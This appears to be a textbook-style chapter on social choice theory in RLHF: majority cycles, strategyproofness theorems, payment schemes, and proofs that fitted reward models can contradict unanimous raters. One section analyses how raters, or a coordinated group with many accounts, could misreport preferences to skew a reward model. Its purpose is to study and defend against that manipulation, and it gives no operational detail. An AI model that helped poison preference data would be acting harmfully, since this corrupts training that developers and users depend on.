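McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when the symmetry fails, majority cycles generally run through the whole space. Someone who controls the order of votes can then use a series of majority votes to move from almost any option to almost any other, even one that everyone likes less than the starting point.

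This result is less of a problem for reward models than for voting, because training fits all the comparisons together and there is no sequence of votes to control. Because of the cycles, no reward can match every majority, but the mismatches may be confined to pairs of options at similar distances from the centre of the voters' ideals. Miller explains this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters' ideals in half. If its radius is r, any option beats every option that lies more than 2r further from the yolk's centre. A reward that falls with distance from that centre would therefore agree with the majority on all such pairs.

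The yolk is often small. In simulations with several hundred voters spread around one centre, its radius was about a quarter of the radius for most small groups. Feld, Grofman and Miller concluded that plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre. But if voters form two separate camps, the yolk can be large and sit at the edge of the bigger camp, and one voter changing sides can move it to the other camp. Raters split over a political question might form two such camps.

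Another way to recover something like Black's result is to require more than a bare majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Roughly, the voters' ideals must thin out smoothly around one centre, as in a bell curve. Any straight cut through the mean then leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the voters, or about 63%, on either side. If voters prefer the nearer option, a challenger's supporters all lie on the challenger's side of a line halfway between it and the mean, so they too make up at most about 63%.

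The 64% figure holds for any number of dimensions, but only under a condition on how voters are distributed. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that without such a condition, an unbeaten option is certain to exist in m dimensions only if a challenger needs more than m/(m + 1) of the vote. That threshold is 67% in two dimensions, 75% in three and about 99% in a hundred. So if raters' ideals cluster around one centre, a reward model that ranks the mean ideal highest can avoid a lopsided defeat, even where no response could win every majority vote.

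### Which disputes lie on one scale

Length is the most plausible case, at least when the answers respond to the same prompt and are otherwise alike. Someone who wants a paragraph should prefer one page to three. Reading level and formality probably work similarly. There are exceptions even here, such as a rater who wants either a one-line answer or a full explanation and finds anything in between useless.

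It is less clear whether preferences about caution are single-peaked. Responses to a risky medical question could run from a full answer, through an answer with warnings, to a refusal. Many raters would have a favourite point on that scale and like responses less the further they are from it. But some might think a vague, heavily hedged answer is worse than either a full answer or an honest refusal. If enough raters ranked the middle option last, a majority cycle would be possible.

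Other disputes have no natural order. Raters who disagree about which of three poems is best, or which religious tradition an answer should draw on, may not agree on which option is in the middle. Some disputes that seem to involve one scale involve several. For example, a rater who picks the shorter of two answers may be reacting to its tone or accuracy.

The textbook chapter *Aggregation* asks how to test whether a preference dataset is roughly single-peaked. The direct way is to have each rater rank three responses and count how many raters put the one in the middle of the scale last. Pooled pairwise choices allow only a weaker test. If everyone is single-peaked by length, anyone who prefers Short to Medium also prefers Short to Long, and anyone who prefers Short to Long also prefers Medium to Long. The share preferring Short to Medium therefore can't exceed the share preferring Short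 to Long, which can't exceed the share preferring Medium to Long. In the running example, these shares are 3/5, 3/5 and 5/5. A clear violation rules out single-peaked preferences, but passing the test doesn't establish them.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on evidence that a small number of dimensions can capture the differences between raters. A developer can then describe each rater with a short list of weights, estimated from very few comparisons. But Black's theorem may not apply, because each rater is still described by more than one number.

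When raters disagree along only one scale, the developer may not need comparisons to settle the dispute. Feld and Grofman suggest asking voters for their ideal points directly. A developer could ask each rater how long the answer should be and take the median. Using the median also gives raters no reason to exaggerate, as the next section explains.

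## Strategic raters and rules that resist them

So far we have assumed that raters are honest, but under Borda scoring some raters can get a result they like better by lying. In the five-rater example, Medium beats Short by 7 points to 6, although three raters put Short first and Medium second. If one of those three falsely ranks Medium last, Medium loses the point for second place on that ballot, and the two answers tie at 6.

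| Short supporters who rank Medium last | Short | Medium | Long | Highest fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 2 | Medium, 0.31 above Short |
| One | 6 | 6 | 3 | Short and Medium tie |
| Two | 6 | 5 | 4 | Short, 0.27 above Medium |

The two Medium supporters can't counter with the same tactic, because they already rank Short last. The lie works because Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so choices between Medium and Long affect the order of Short and Medium. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that raters may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences to a reward model.

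### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

An and Du suggest defending against strategic raters with rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, such as those that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. This works in the five-rater example, where Short wins if everybody is honest and the two Medium supporters can't change that, but it doesn't work in general. In the earlier seven-rater cycle, the Kemeny and maximin rules both choose B, the last choice of the two raters who rank the responses C, A, B. If those two report A, C, B instead, A beats both rivals by 4 to 3 and wins under either rule.

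Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every reasonable voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and return one winner without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always choose the same voter's favourite.

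The theorem requires at least three options because majority voting between two is strategyproof, since a vote for the less preferred option can only help it win. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, because we can use any strategyproof rule to build a collective ranking. To rank A against B, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order of the two, and see which one wins. Repeating this for every pair gives a ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, so there must be a dictator.

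A policy can randomise, but the 1973 theorem covers only deterministic rules. In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that turn rankings into a probability distribution over options. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by lying, for any utilities consistent with their ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over "unilateral" rules, which depend on only one voter's ballot, and "duple" rules, under which only two fixed options can win.

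If the rule must also choose the option that everybody ranks first whenever there is one, and there are at least three options, only random dictatorship remains. It draws a rater, with chances fixed in advance, and chooses that rater's favourite. In the five-rater example with equal chances, it produces Short 60% of the time and Medium 40%. No rater can gain by lying, because a rater's ballot matters only when that rater is drawn, and an honest ballot then gets them their favourite.

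### What one dishonest rater can do

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues apply these ideas to reward learning in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They describe each response by known features, such as length or formality, and assume that a rater's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features. Each rater judges n pairs of responses that the developer chose in advance. An honest rater's picks follow the Bradley-Terry model with the rater's true weights, while a strategic rater picks as if they had different weights.

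In their definition, an RLHF method is strategyproof if no rater can increase their expected utility from the final policy by using false weights instead of their true ones, whatever data the other raters supply. A method is ε-strategyproof if lying can never increase a rater's expected utility by more than ε.

They show that two existing methods fail this test. One fits a reward for each rater and maximises total welfare, and the other maximises the welfare of the worst-off rater. A single rater who lies can do enormous damage under the first method.

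Suppose four of five raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.25 each, and the fifth cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. One response scores almost 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The other scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on rhyme, and very slightly more on bullet points, which nobody cares about, than the first response scores on accuracy. If all the raters are honest, the accurate response wins with a total welfare of almost 1. But if the fifth rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the other response wins narrowly. The fifth rater gains 0.01 by lying, while the combined welfare of the other four falls from almost 1 to 0.

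The example depends on the honest raters having weak preferences and on the method using the liar's claimed strength without adjustment. If every rater's weights had to have the same overall size, one rater in five could not outweigh the other four in this way. The example is a worst case, but it shows that a method that is nearly optimal when all raters are honest can become nearly worthless when one of them lies.

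### The price of ruling out lies

If a developer insists on a strategyproof method, the loss in welfare can be large. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. They prove this by converting an RLHF method into a voting rule.

1. Start with any election with k voters and at least four options. Turn each option into a response with a feature of its own, and each voter into a rater. The rater values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and all the others at almost nothing, in the same order as on the ballot.

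2. Run the RLHF method with perfect data and call the response it chooses the winner of the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, it must have a dictator or choose from at most two options.

3. Suppose there is a dictator, who ranks A first and B second. Let the other k − 1 raters rank B first and A last. The method chooses A, for a total welfare of about 1. B would have given nearly k.

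4. Suppose instead that only two responses can ever win. Let all the raters agree on a ranking that puts two other responses on top. The method then delivers almost no welfare.

With five raters the bound is 20%, and with 40, roughly the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, it is 2.5%. More data can't improve the bound, because it holds even with perfect data.

The published argument establishes the bound for policies that always give the same response, but not fully for those that randomise. Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires honesty to be best under every set of utilities that fits a ranking, but this argument assigns each ranking one fixed set. RLHF data can also reveal how strong preferences are. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, explicitly describing all the strategyproof rules for people who compare lotteries by expected utility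 is a long-standing open problem.

Random dictatorship does reach 1/k if no utility is negative. Each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, which they value at least as much as the response with the highest total welfare.

### Medians on a line

Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed that voters may hold any ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, as in Black's theorem, some strategyproof rules are not dictatorships. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that one such rule is to choose the median of the voters' reported peaks.

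If a rater's ideal length is above the median, reporting a higher one leaves the median unchanged, and reporting one below the median can only lower the result, moving it away from what the rater wants. The same holds in reverse for a rater whose ideal is below the median, and a rater whose ideal is the median already has the best possible result.

The mean is not protected in this way. In the previous section's example, the median ideal was 200 words and the mean 248. If one of the two raters who wanted 320 words claims to want 680, the mean rises to 320, while the median stays at 200. Since noisy comparisons can push a fitted reward towards the mean, they can also give raters a reason to exaggerate.

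Moulin also described the alternatives to the plain median, which add fixed "phantom" peaks to the raters' real ones before taking the median. A developer could favour shorter answers, for example, by placing enough phantoms at the low end. The rule would still be strategyproof because no rater can move a phantom.

### The Pessimistic Median algorithm

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median rule to responses with many features. Their Pessimistic Median algorithm works as follows:

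1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each rater's picks, which gives an estimated weight for each feature.
2. Around each rater's estimates, draw a region that probably contains the true weights. The region shrinks as the rater judges more pairs.
3. For every way of choosing one set of weights from each rater's region, take the median weight for each feature. This produces a set of possible medians.
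4. Score each policy by its worst result over that set.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the average feature values policies can achieve fill a box, so that the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting any other. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if negative.

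With an odd number of raters, the median weight is positive exactly when most raters have a positive weight. The algorithm is therefore equivalent to a separate majority vote on each feature, between "more" and "less". A rater who exaggerates a weight gains no extra influence, and one who reverses its sign can only help the side they oppose.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, it would be exactly strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them, a small error can flip the sign of a weight near zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

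C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant, d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each rater judges. The number κ is large if the rater's pairs leave some possible policies poorly covered. Halving the possible gain takes roughly four times as many judgments from each rater.

When the raters are honest, the welfare lost relative to the best policy is at most

C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × c × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

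where c measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in ways that can never hurt them, since such exaggeration keeps the signs correct. The second term grows with the number of raters. Doubling k requires about four times as many judgments per rater to keep that term from growing, or eight times as many in total.

The first term is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean, and to vanish as the number of raters grows. This is right if the raters' weights are distributed symmetrically, but the published proof applies it too broadly, to any distribution with thin tails. In the Pell Grant example, the mean benefit of the information is +1.2 but the median is −1, so the algorithm would omit the grant however many students the company asked.

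The box assumption is also hard to satisfy, since an answer can't be very brief and cover every detail. When features trade off like this, raters can again benefit from exaggerating. Suppose the developer must choose between a detailed answer and a brief one, and three raters give detail and brevity weights of (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 2.5). The median weights are 2 for detail and 2.5 for brevity, so the brief answer wins. If the first rater, who prefers detail, claims a weight of 10 for it, the median for detail rises to 3 and the detailed answer wins.

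### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* by having raters vote on a model's choices instead of on features. In their setting, a deployed model faces many queries, each of which asks it to choose between two given responses. As before, each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. They summarise the model by its impact, a list with one number per feature:

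impact = average over queries of (first response's features − second response's features) × (chance of choosing the first − 1/2).

Impact measures how much more of a feature, such as length, the model's choices yield than coin tosses would. If the first response is always 100 words longer and the model chooses it 80% of the time, the impact on length is 100 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 30 words. A person who values each extra word at 0.01 gains 0.3.

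A person's welfare is the sum over the features of their weight times the impact, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone. The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any average of two possible impacts is also possible, at least as a limit. Questions about a complicated model can therefore be restated as questions about points in this set, which is simpler to study.

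This makes it easy to construct strategyproof rules. For each query, every rater's reported weights count as a vote for one of the two responses. The developer can use any rule that turns the votes into probabilities, as long as an extra vote for a response never lowers its probability and a unanimous vote gives the chosen response probability 1. Majority voting qualifies, and so does giving each response a probability equal to its share of the vote.

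Any such rule is strategyproof. A rater's welfare is a sum over queries, and their vote on one query affects only that query's term. Voting for the response they prefer can never reduce that term, and reporting their weights honestly produces the best vote on every query. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the rule counts only which response a rater votes for.

Choosing each response with probability equal to its share of the vote is equivalent to random dictatorship, since the model could instead draw a rater at random for each query and answer as that rater would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model whose own choices are partly random can match the expected impact of this lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, without drawing raters.

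Random dictatorship ignores strength of preference, however. In the Pell Grant example, it would mention the grant 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.24 per student. Always mentioning it would give 1.2, and tossing a coin would give 0.6. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare. This doesn't conflict with its 1/k guarantee, which applies when utilities can't be negative. Here they measure welfare against a coin toss, so people can lose as well as gain. (A later section covers how much welfare the rule lost on real preference data.)

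The main limitation is that each query has only two possible answers. With two answers, majority voting is already strategyproof and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. The two-answer setting fits a system that decides which of two patients gets a kidney better than it fits a chatbot, which can write any response. With more than two options, random dictatorship is still strategyproof, but majority voting isn't.

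### How RLHF can be both manipulable and nearly strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also reach a conclusion about ordinary RLHF that seems to contradict the Borda result. If the training comparisons have the same mix of queries as deployment, the fitted model has exactly the same impact as a procedure that draws a random rater for each query and copies their pick. This follows from the equation behind the Borda theorem, in which the fit reproduces average shares. If raters always pick the response they prefer and each judges the same mix of queries, the procedure is a random dictatorship. RLHF would therefore be strategyproof, although the five-rater example shows that Borda scoring is not.

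Part of the explanation is what raters may misreport. If honest raters are noisy, they can gain by exaggerating. A rater who values Short at 1 more than Medium honestly picks Short 73% of the time. Picking it 88% of the time, as if the gap were 2, makes the model choose Short more often, and a larger exaggeration is always better still. When raters are perfectly consistent, they have no room left to exaggerate. The gap between RLHF and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. (It is debatable whether this kind of exaggeration is really dishonest, since the rater only picks their true favourite more reliably.)

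The Short supporter in the five-rater example instead reverses a true preference by picking Long over Medium. Whether this helps the rater depends on how the trained model behaves. The table compares three cases in which one Short supporter lies this way. In the middle case, the starting policy produces the three answers equally often and β = 1.

| How the model answers | Honest: Short, Medium, Long | One lie: Short, Medium, Long | Does the lie pay? |
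|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the answer with the highest reward | 0%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% (if it breaks the tie at random) | Yes |
| Follows the ideal policy over all three answers | 38%, 51%, 11% | 41%, 41%, 18% | Only if the rater likes Medium little more than Long |
| Chooses between two of the answers, with each pair equally common and chances from the Bradley-Terry model | 40%, 47%, 13% | 40%, 40%, 20% | No |

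In the last case, Short's share stays at 40% because the fit reproduces each answer's average share and the lie changes no comparison that involves Short. The lie only moves some probability from Medium to Long, which the liar likes least. In the first case, only the order of the rewards matters, so the small drop in Medium's score can make Medium lose. In the middle case, the lie benefits the rater only if their utility for Medium is less than about a third of the way from their utility for Long to their utility for Short.

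Both results are therefore correct, but they describe different systems. Chatbots are closer to the first two cases than to the third, because they choose among many responses and developers train them to produce highly rewarded ones. The amplification of small reward errors that Halpern and colleagues describe probably applies to raters' successful lies too, so the strategyproof limit is weak reassurance about a heavily optimised chatbot.

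### Paying for honesty

Another approach attaches payments to reports. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several customers with different preferences. They show that if the company simply maximises total reported welfare, customers usually do better by misreporting. Their remedy extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) scheme from auction theory, in which each participant pays for the loss their report imposes on the others.

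Suppose one customer values a formal assistant at 5 more than a casual one, and another values the casual one at 3 more. The company trains the formal assistant and charges the first customer 3. If the second customer falsely claims a value of 6, they get the casual assistant but pay 5 for something worth 3 to them. Each customer does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports. Sun and colleagues show that this remains approximately true when the company observes preferences with some error.

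*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses payments, but combines the outputs of several models as they generate text instead of training a new one. It contrasts this setting with RLHF, where researchers generally assume that raters report their preferences honestly.

Charging participants makes sense for paying customers but not for hired raters. For hired raters, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points to older schemes that reward honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. Output agreement pays people when their answers match. Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict what others will answer, and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. These schemes give raters a reason to be attentive, but output agreement also gives a rater with unusual tastes a reason to hide them, which would remove disagreement that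 a developer may want to measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because payments are often impractical.

### What a rater would need to gain by lying

The theorems establish that profitable lies exist, but not that raters can find them. An and Du describe raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but a rater may also need to know roughly what the others think. Suppose the last two raters in the five-rater example actually rank the answers Long, Medium, Short. If everyone ranks honestly, Short wins with 6 points to Medium's 5 and Long's 4. If all three Short supporters rank Medium last because they mistakenly see it as the main rival, Long, the answer they like least, wins with 7 points.

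Raters also have limited control over the data. The developer decides which pairs they see, so a rater may never see the pair on which a lie would help. A rater who supplies 2.5% of the judgments on every pair can lower a rival's Borda score by at most 0.025, so a lone liar can change only close results. A developer could also notice a false pick, but only if several people judge each pair. For example, the Short supporter who picks Long over Medium contradicts all four other raters.

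Hired raters may not care enough about the final model to rate strategically. Their pay may depend on passing quality checks, and many will never use the system they help to train. Customers and political groups have more at stake.

Raters may also not need a clever strategy. A reward model generalises from the responses that raters judge to those they don't, so a group could mark down every answer with a certain slant and expect the effect to spread to new prompts. The group would need enough accounts and a shared goal, but no knowledge of Borda scores or other raters' exact rankings. A later section covers whether anyone has manipulated a deployed system this way.

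## Why a reward model can contradict unanimous raters

A reward model's ability to generalise can also lead it to rank A below B even when every rater prefers A and reports that preference honestly.

Under the Borda theorem, a reward model can't contradict unanimous raters, but the theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. If every rater prefers A to B, then any rater who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it. The share of raters who prefer A to each third response is therefore at least as large as the share who prefer B to it, and A wins every comparison with B. So A has the higher Borda score and the higher reward. A neural network's scores can't be set independently, because adjusting a parameter to correct one score changes others too.

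### The linear setting

The simplest model with shared parameters comes from Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. As in the work on strategic raters, each response has a list of features, x₁ to x_d, and each rater ranks responses by a personal weighted sum of them. Here the fitted reward must be a weighted sum too,

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d,

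with the same weights for every response. Doubling all the weights changes no ranking, so only the direction of the list of weights matters for the order. A real reward model fits this description if the developer freezes everything except the last layer. The earlier layers then turn each response into a fixed list of numbers, and the last layer takes a weighted sum.

Scoring every response with the same weights rules out many rankings. If length is the only feature, for example, a linear reward can rank the shortest or longest response first, but never one of medium length.

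Ge and colleagues study methods that choose the weights by minimising a total loss, to which each comparison adds ℓ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)). They prove that any such method can violate unanimity if ℓ is convex (its curve never bends downwards), never decreases, and takes some value below ℓ(0). The Bradley-Terry loss and other common losses meet these conditions. The same methods can also fail to reproduce the majority ranking, even when such a ranking exists and some set of weights would produce it.

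The proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The two features could be, for example, detail and warmth. 60% of raters might value both equally, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
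| Copy of C | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

The data also include copies of A and B with 0.01 less detail. Every rater prefers the copy of C to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the copy below C.

This happens because the raters split 60 to 40 on all the other pairs, so the fit makes the reward gap between A and B about the same as the gap between B and C. Going from B to A adds one unit of detail, while going from C to B adds one unit of detail and one of warmth. The gaps can be about equal only if the weight on warmth is close to zero, and the fitted weights are 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for warmth. To rank the copy above C, the weight on warmth would have to be more than half the weight on detail. Ranking the copy higher would barely reduce the loss on that pair, because C and its copy are so similar that the pair adds about 0.69 to the loss whichever comes first.

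The two responses in the reversed pair are nearly identical, but a linear reward makes the same mistake with responses that differ more. For example, a new response might have a detail score of −1 and a warmth score of 2. Every rater values it at 1 more than C, yet its reward is about 0.21 lower. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that produces the two equally often, the ideal policy would produce C about eight times as often as the response everyone prefers.

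(The proof as published contains a slip, since the majority it describes would actually prefer C to the copy. Rawat fixes this by moving the copy, as in the table. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, also note the error and say that the theorem survives a correction.)

### A limited budget of reward differences

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reduce the problem to one rater and three responses. They fix the size of the reward's weights by requiring their squares to sum to 1. The table uses one set of numbers that fits their example, with rater weights of 0.5 and 1.

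| Response | First feature | Second feature | Rater's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The only rater ranks the responses A, C, B, and the fitted reward ranks them A, B, C.

Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from both B and C by about one unit of the first feature. Putting nearly all the weight on that feature makes both gaps about 1, which lowers the loss a lot. B and C are so close together that no allowed weights can make their gap larger than 0.14, so ordering them correctly lowers the loss very little. The fitted reward has a total loss of 1.34. The rater's own weights, scaled to the allowed size, give the right order but have a loss of 1.68, and any allowed weights that give the right order have a loss of at least 1.49.

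Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Most of the budget goes to comparisons in directions that are common in the data, or between responses that differ greatly, because errors on those increase the loss more. A preference about a rare or small difference may get none of it, even if all the raters agree.

With a single rater, removing the limit on the weights removes the mistake, because scaling up the rater's own weights brings the loss as close to zero as the developer likes. When raters disagree, their disagreement limits the weights even if the developer doesn't. If some raters pick A over B and others pick B over A, a large gap between the two scores in either direction raises the loss, which keeps the weights small. In the detail and warmth example, the disputes over A, B and C have this effect. A penalty on large weights, which developers often add for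 other reasons, would also limit them.

### Whether a more flexible reward model helps

Replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible function doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three raters. Two raters care only about the first feature, and the third cares only about the second. The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

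1. Put two of the responses in exactly the same place, and work out the best free scores for the whole list.

2. Place the other responses so that a very simple reward, minus the sum of the two features, gives exactly these scores. In this arrangement, responses with more of the first feature have much less of the second, so a reward that falls as either feature grows still follows the majority's order. Use enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree produces these scores.

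3. Now give one of the two identical responses slightly more of both features. All three raters prefer it to its twin. The best polynomial hardly changes, so it still falls as either feature grows, and it ranks the preferred response lower.

A longer proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer of a fixed width of at least two units, as long as the parameters are bounded. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but haven't proved it.

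These proofs fix the type of reward model first and then construct responses on which the best fit contradicts unanimous raters. If the responses are fixed first, a flexible enough model can give each one its own score. The Borda argument then applies again, and the best fit respects every unanimous preference among those responses, though it guarantees nothing about others. Even a linear reward is flexible enough when the responses outnumber the features by at most one and their feature vectors are affinely independent.

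Richer features also let a reward model distinguish more responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that this has a drawback. They split the excess loss, the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the raters' shares, into two parts. One comes from features that make different responses look the same, and the other from patterns of preference that no single reward can fit, such as majority cycles.

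Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the features don't distinguish A from C, both get the same reward, and the model misses the preference between them. If the features separate all three, the model still can't fit all three majorities exactly, because each requires a reward gap of 0.69 and the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

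Dong and colleagues prove that finer features reduce the first part of the excess loss and raise a lower bound on the second. In their experiments on synthetic data and real preferences, such as joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

A reward model with finer features can ignore the extra detail, so its best possible loss is never higher, and loss is not a good reason to prefer coarse features. In the three-way cycle, either set of features gives all three responses the same best reward and an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. If the total loss rises as the features get finer, the cause must be something else, such as an imperfect fit. Coarse features are worse for unanimity, because a model that can't distinguish two responses must give them the same reward even when every rater agrees on which is better.

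### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Fitting gives more weight to comparisons that are common and have long difference vectors, so a developer could try to change the comparisons instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this works for linear rewards in an idealised case, where the difference vectors all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two raters' reward vectors point in different directions, the fitted reward then respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody has compared.

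When comparisons are evenly spread, each rater's loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and the angle between the reward's direction and the rater's own. Suppose the reward contradicts a unanimous preference for some change in the features. Tilting the reward towards that change, while keeping the size of its weights the same, reduces its angle to every rater's direction and so lowers every rater's loss. The original reward therefore can't have been the best fit.

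Spreading the differences in features evenly across directions isn't enough if their lengths vary with direction, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a counterexample in two dimensions. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Language models represent each response with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so there are many directions to cover, and nobody has yet worked out how many comparisons that would take. Whether the directions are evenly spread also depends on which features the developer uses, which is also a problem for the clone-robust loss.

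Even in the idealised case, the fitted reward may not reproduce a majority ranking, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51% of raters have one preference direction and 49% have another, a reward required to follow the majority would match the first group completely, then switch to the second if a few raters changed sides. A developer may reasonably prefer a reward between the two.

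### Written principles as voters

Large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously, so unanimity is a weak requirement for ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the requirement matters more when the "voters" are written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model compares responses using a list of principles, and the developer trains on those comparisons. Each principle then counts as one vote on each pair, such as for the more helpful response or the less toxic one.

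If there are only two principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, they will often agree. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. This is much harder to defend than overriding some raters in a dispute about taste.

The linear assumption may also be more realistic for principles. Some evidence suggests that language models represent certain high-level concepts roughly as directions in their internal features, so "less toxic" might correspond to one direction, though a person's overall taste in answers probably doesn't. Using principles also makes the problem easier to detect, because a model can judge the same pair of answers by every principle. When all the judgments agree, the developer can check whether the reward model ranks the pair the same way. But someone still has to choose the principles,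 and the loss still determines how to trade them off when they conflict.

### A rule that respects unanimity

Fitting to majority labels restores unanimity when each response's score can be set independently, but not always when the scores depend on shared weights. Ge and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the majority winner of each pair can always respect unanimity with a linear reward. The majorities may form a ranking that no weights can produce, so the method has to contradict at least one of them. Because it doesn't use the size of each majority, it may contradict a unanimous one. A linear version of the Kemeny rule uses those sizes, but it can violate unanimity too.

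They therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. Count each response's majority wins, as in the Copeland rule.
2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that keep every unanimous pair in the right order.
3. Give first place to the response with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking.
4. Fill second place in the same way, given the first choice, and continue down the list.

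Each check determines whether any weights satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly. The resulting ranking respects unanimity, matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it, and puts a majority's first choice first. Moving the winner up on some rater's list never makes it lose. A weakness the rule shares with Copeland is that two groups of raters can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when pooled.

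Rawat simulated the detail and warmth example with noisy raters to compare the Bradley-Terry fit with this rule, using 30 runs at each of seven sample sizes, from 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair. As the data grew, the share of Bradley-Terry fits that violated unanimity rose to 100%, as did the share that missed the majority ranking. Chance errors sometimes push the fit to the right answer when there are few comparisons, but it settles on the wrong one as the number grows. Collecting more data of the same kind therefore makes this failure more certain.

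The alternative rule never violated unanimity because it directly enforces the order of unanimous pairs. With 100 or more comparisons per pair, it also matched the majority ranking in every run. Both methods ranked A first, which is the worst outcome for the 40% of raters who dislike detail. The simulation therefore confirms the theorem but shows no gain for raters if the policy only produces the top-ranked response.

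The rule also requires developers to know which pairs are unanimous and which option wins each majority contest, but most datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if the raters' rankings don't come from linear weights, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous pair, in which case the rule returns nothing. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and say their goal was not to outperform existing RLHF methods.

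### How often a fitted reward reverses agreement

The theorems prove that unanimity can fail, and their examples place responses with great care to make it happen. They give no rate for real data. Nasipuri and colleagues come closest to measuring one. They begin by giving each response a small adjustment of its own:

r(y) = weighted sum of features + adjustment for y.

A linear program finds the smallest total adjustment that correctly orders every unanimous pair and as many majority preferences as can be kept after breaking any cycles. This total measures how far the raters' preferences are from those a linear reward can represent. Unlike leximax Copeland, this method always returns an answer.

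A new response has no adjustment, however, so only the weighted sum can score responses outside the original data. A second version of the program therefore also penalises pairs that the weighted sum alone gets wrong.

The test of the weighted sums used data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements about a topic. Each trial used 500 of these groups, and a standard language model turned every statement into 768 features.

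| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
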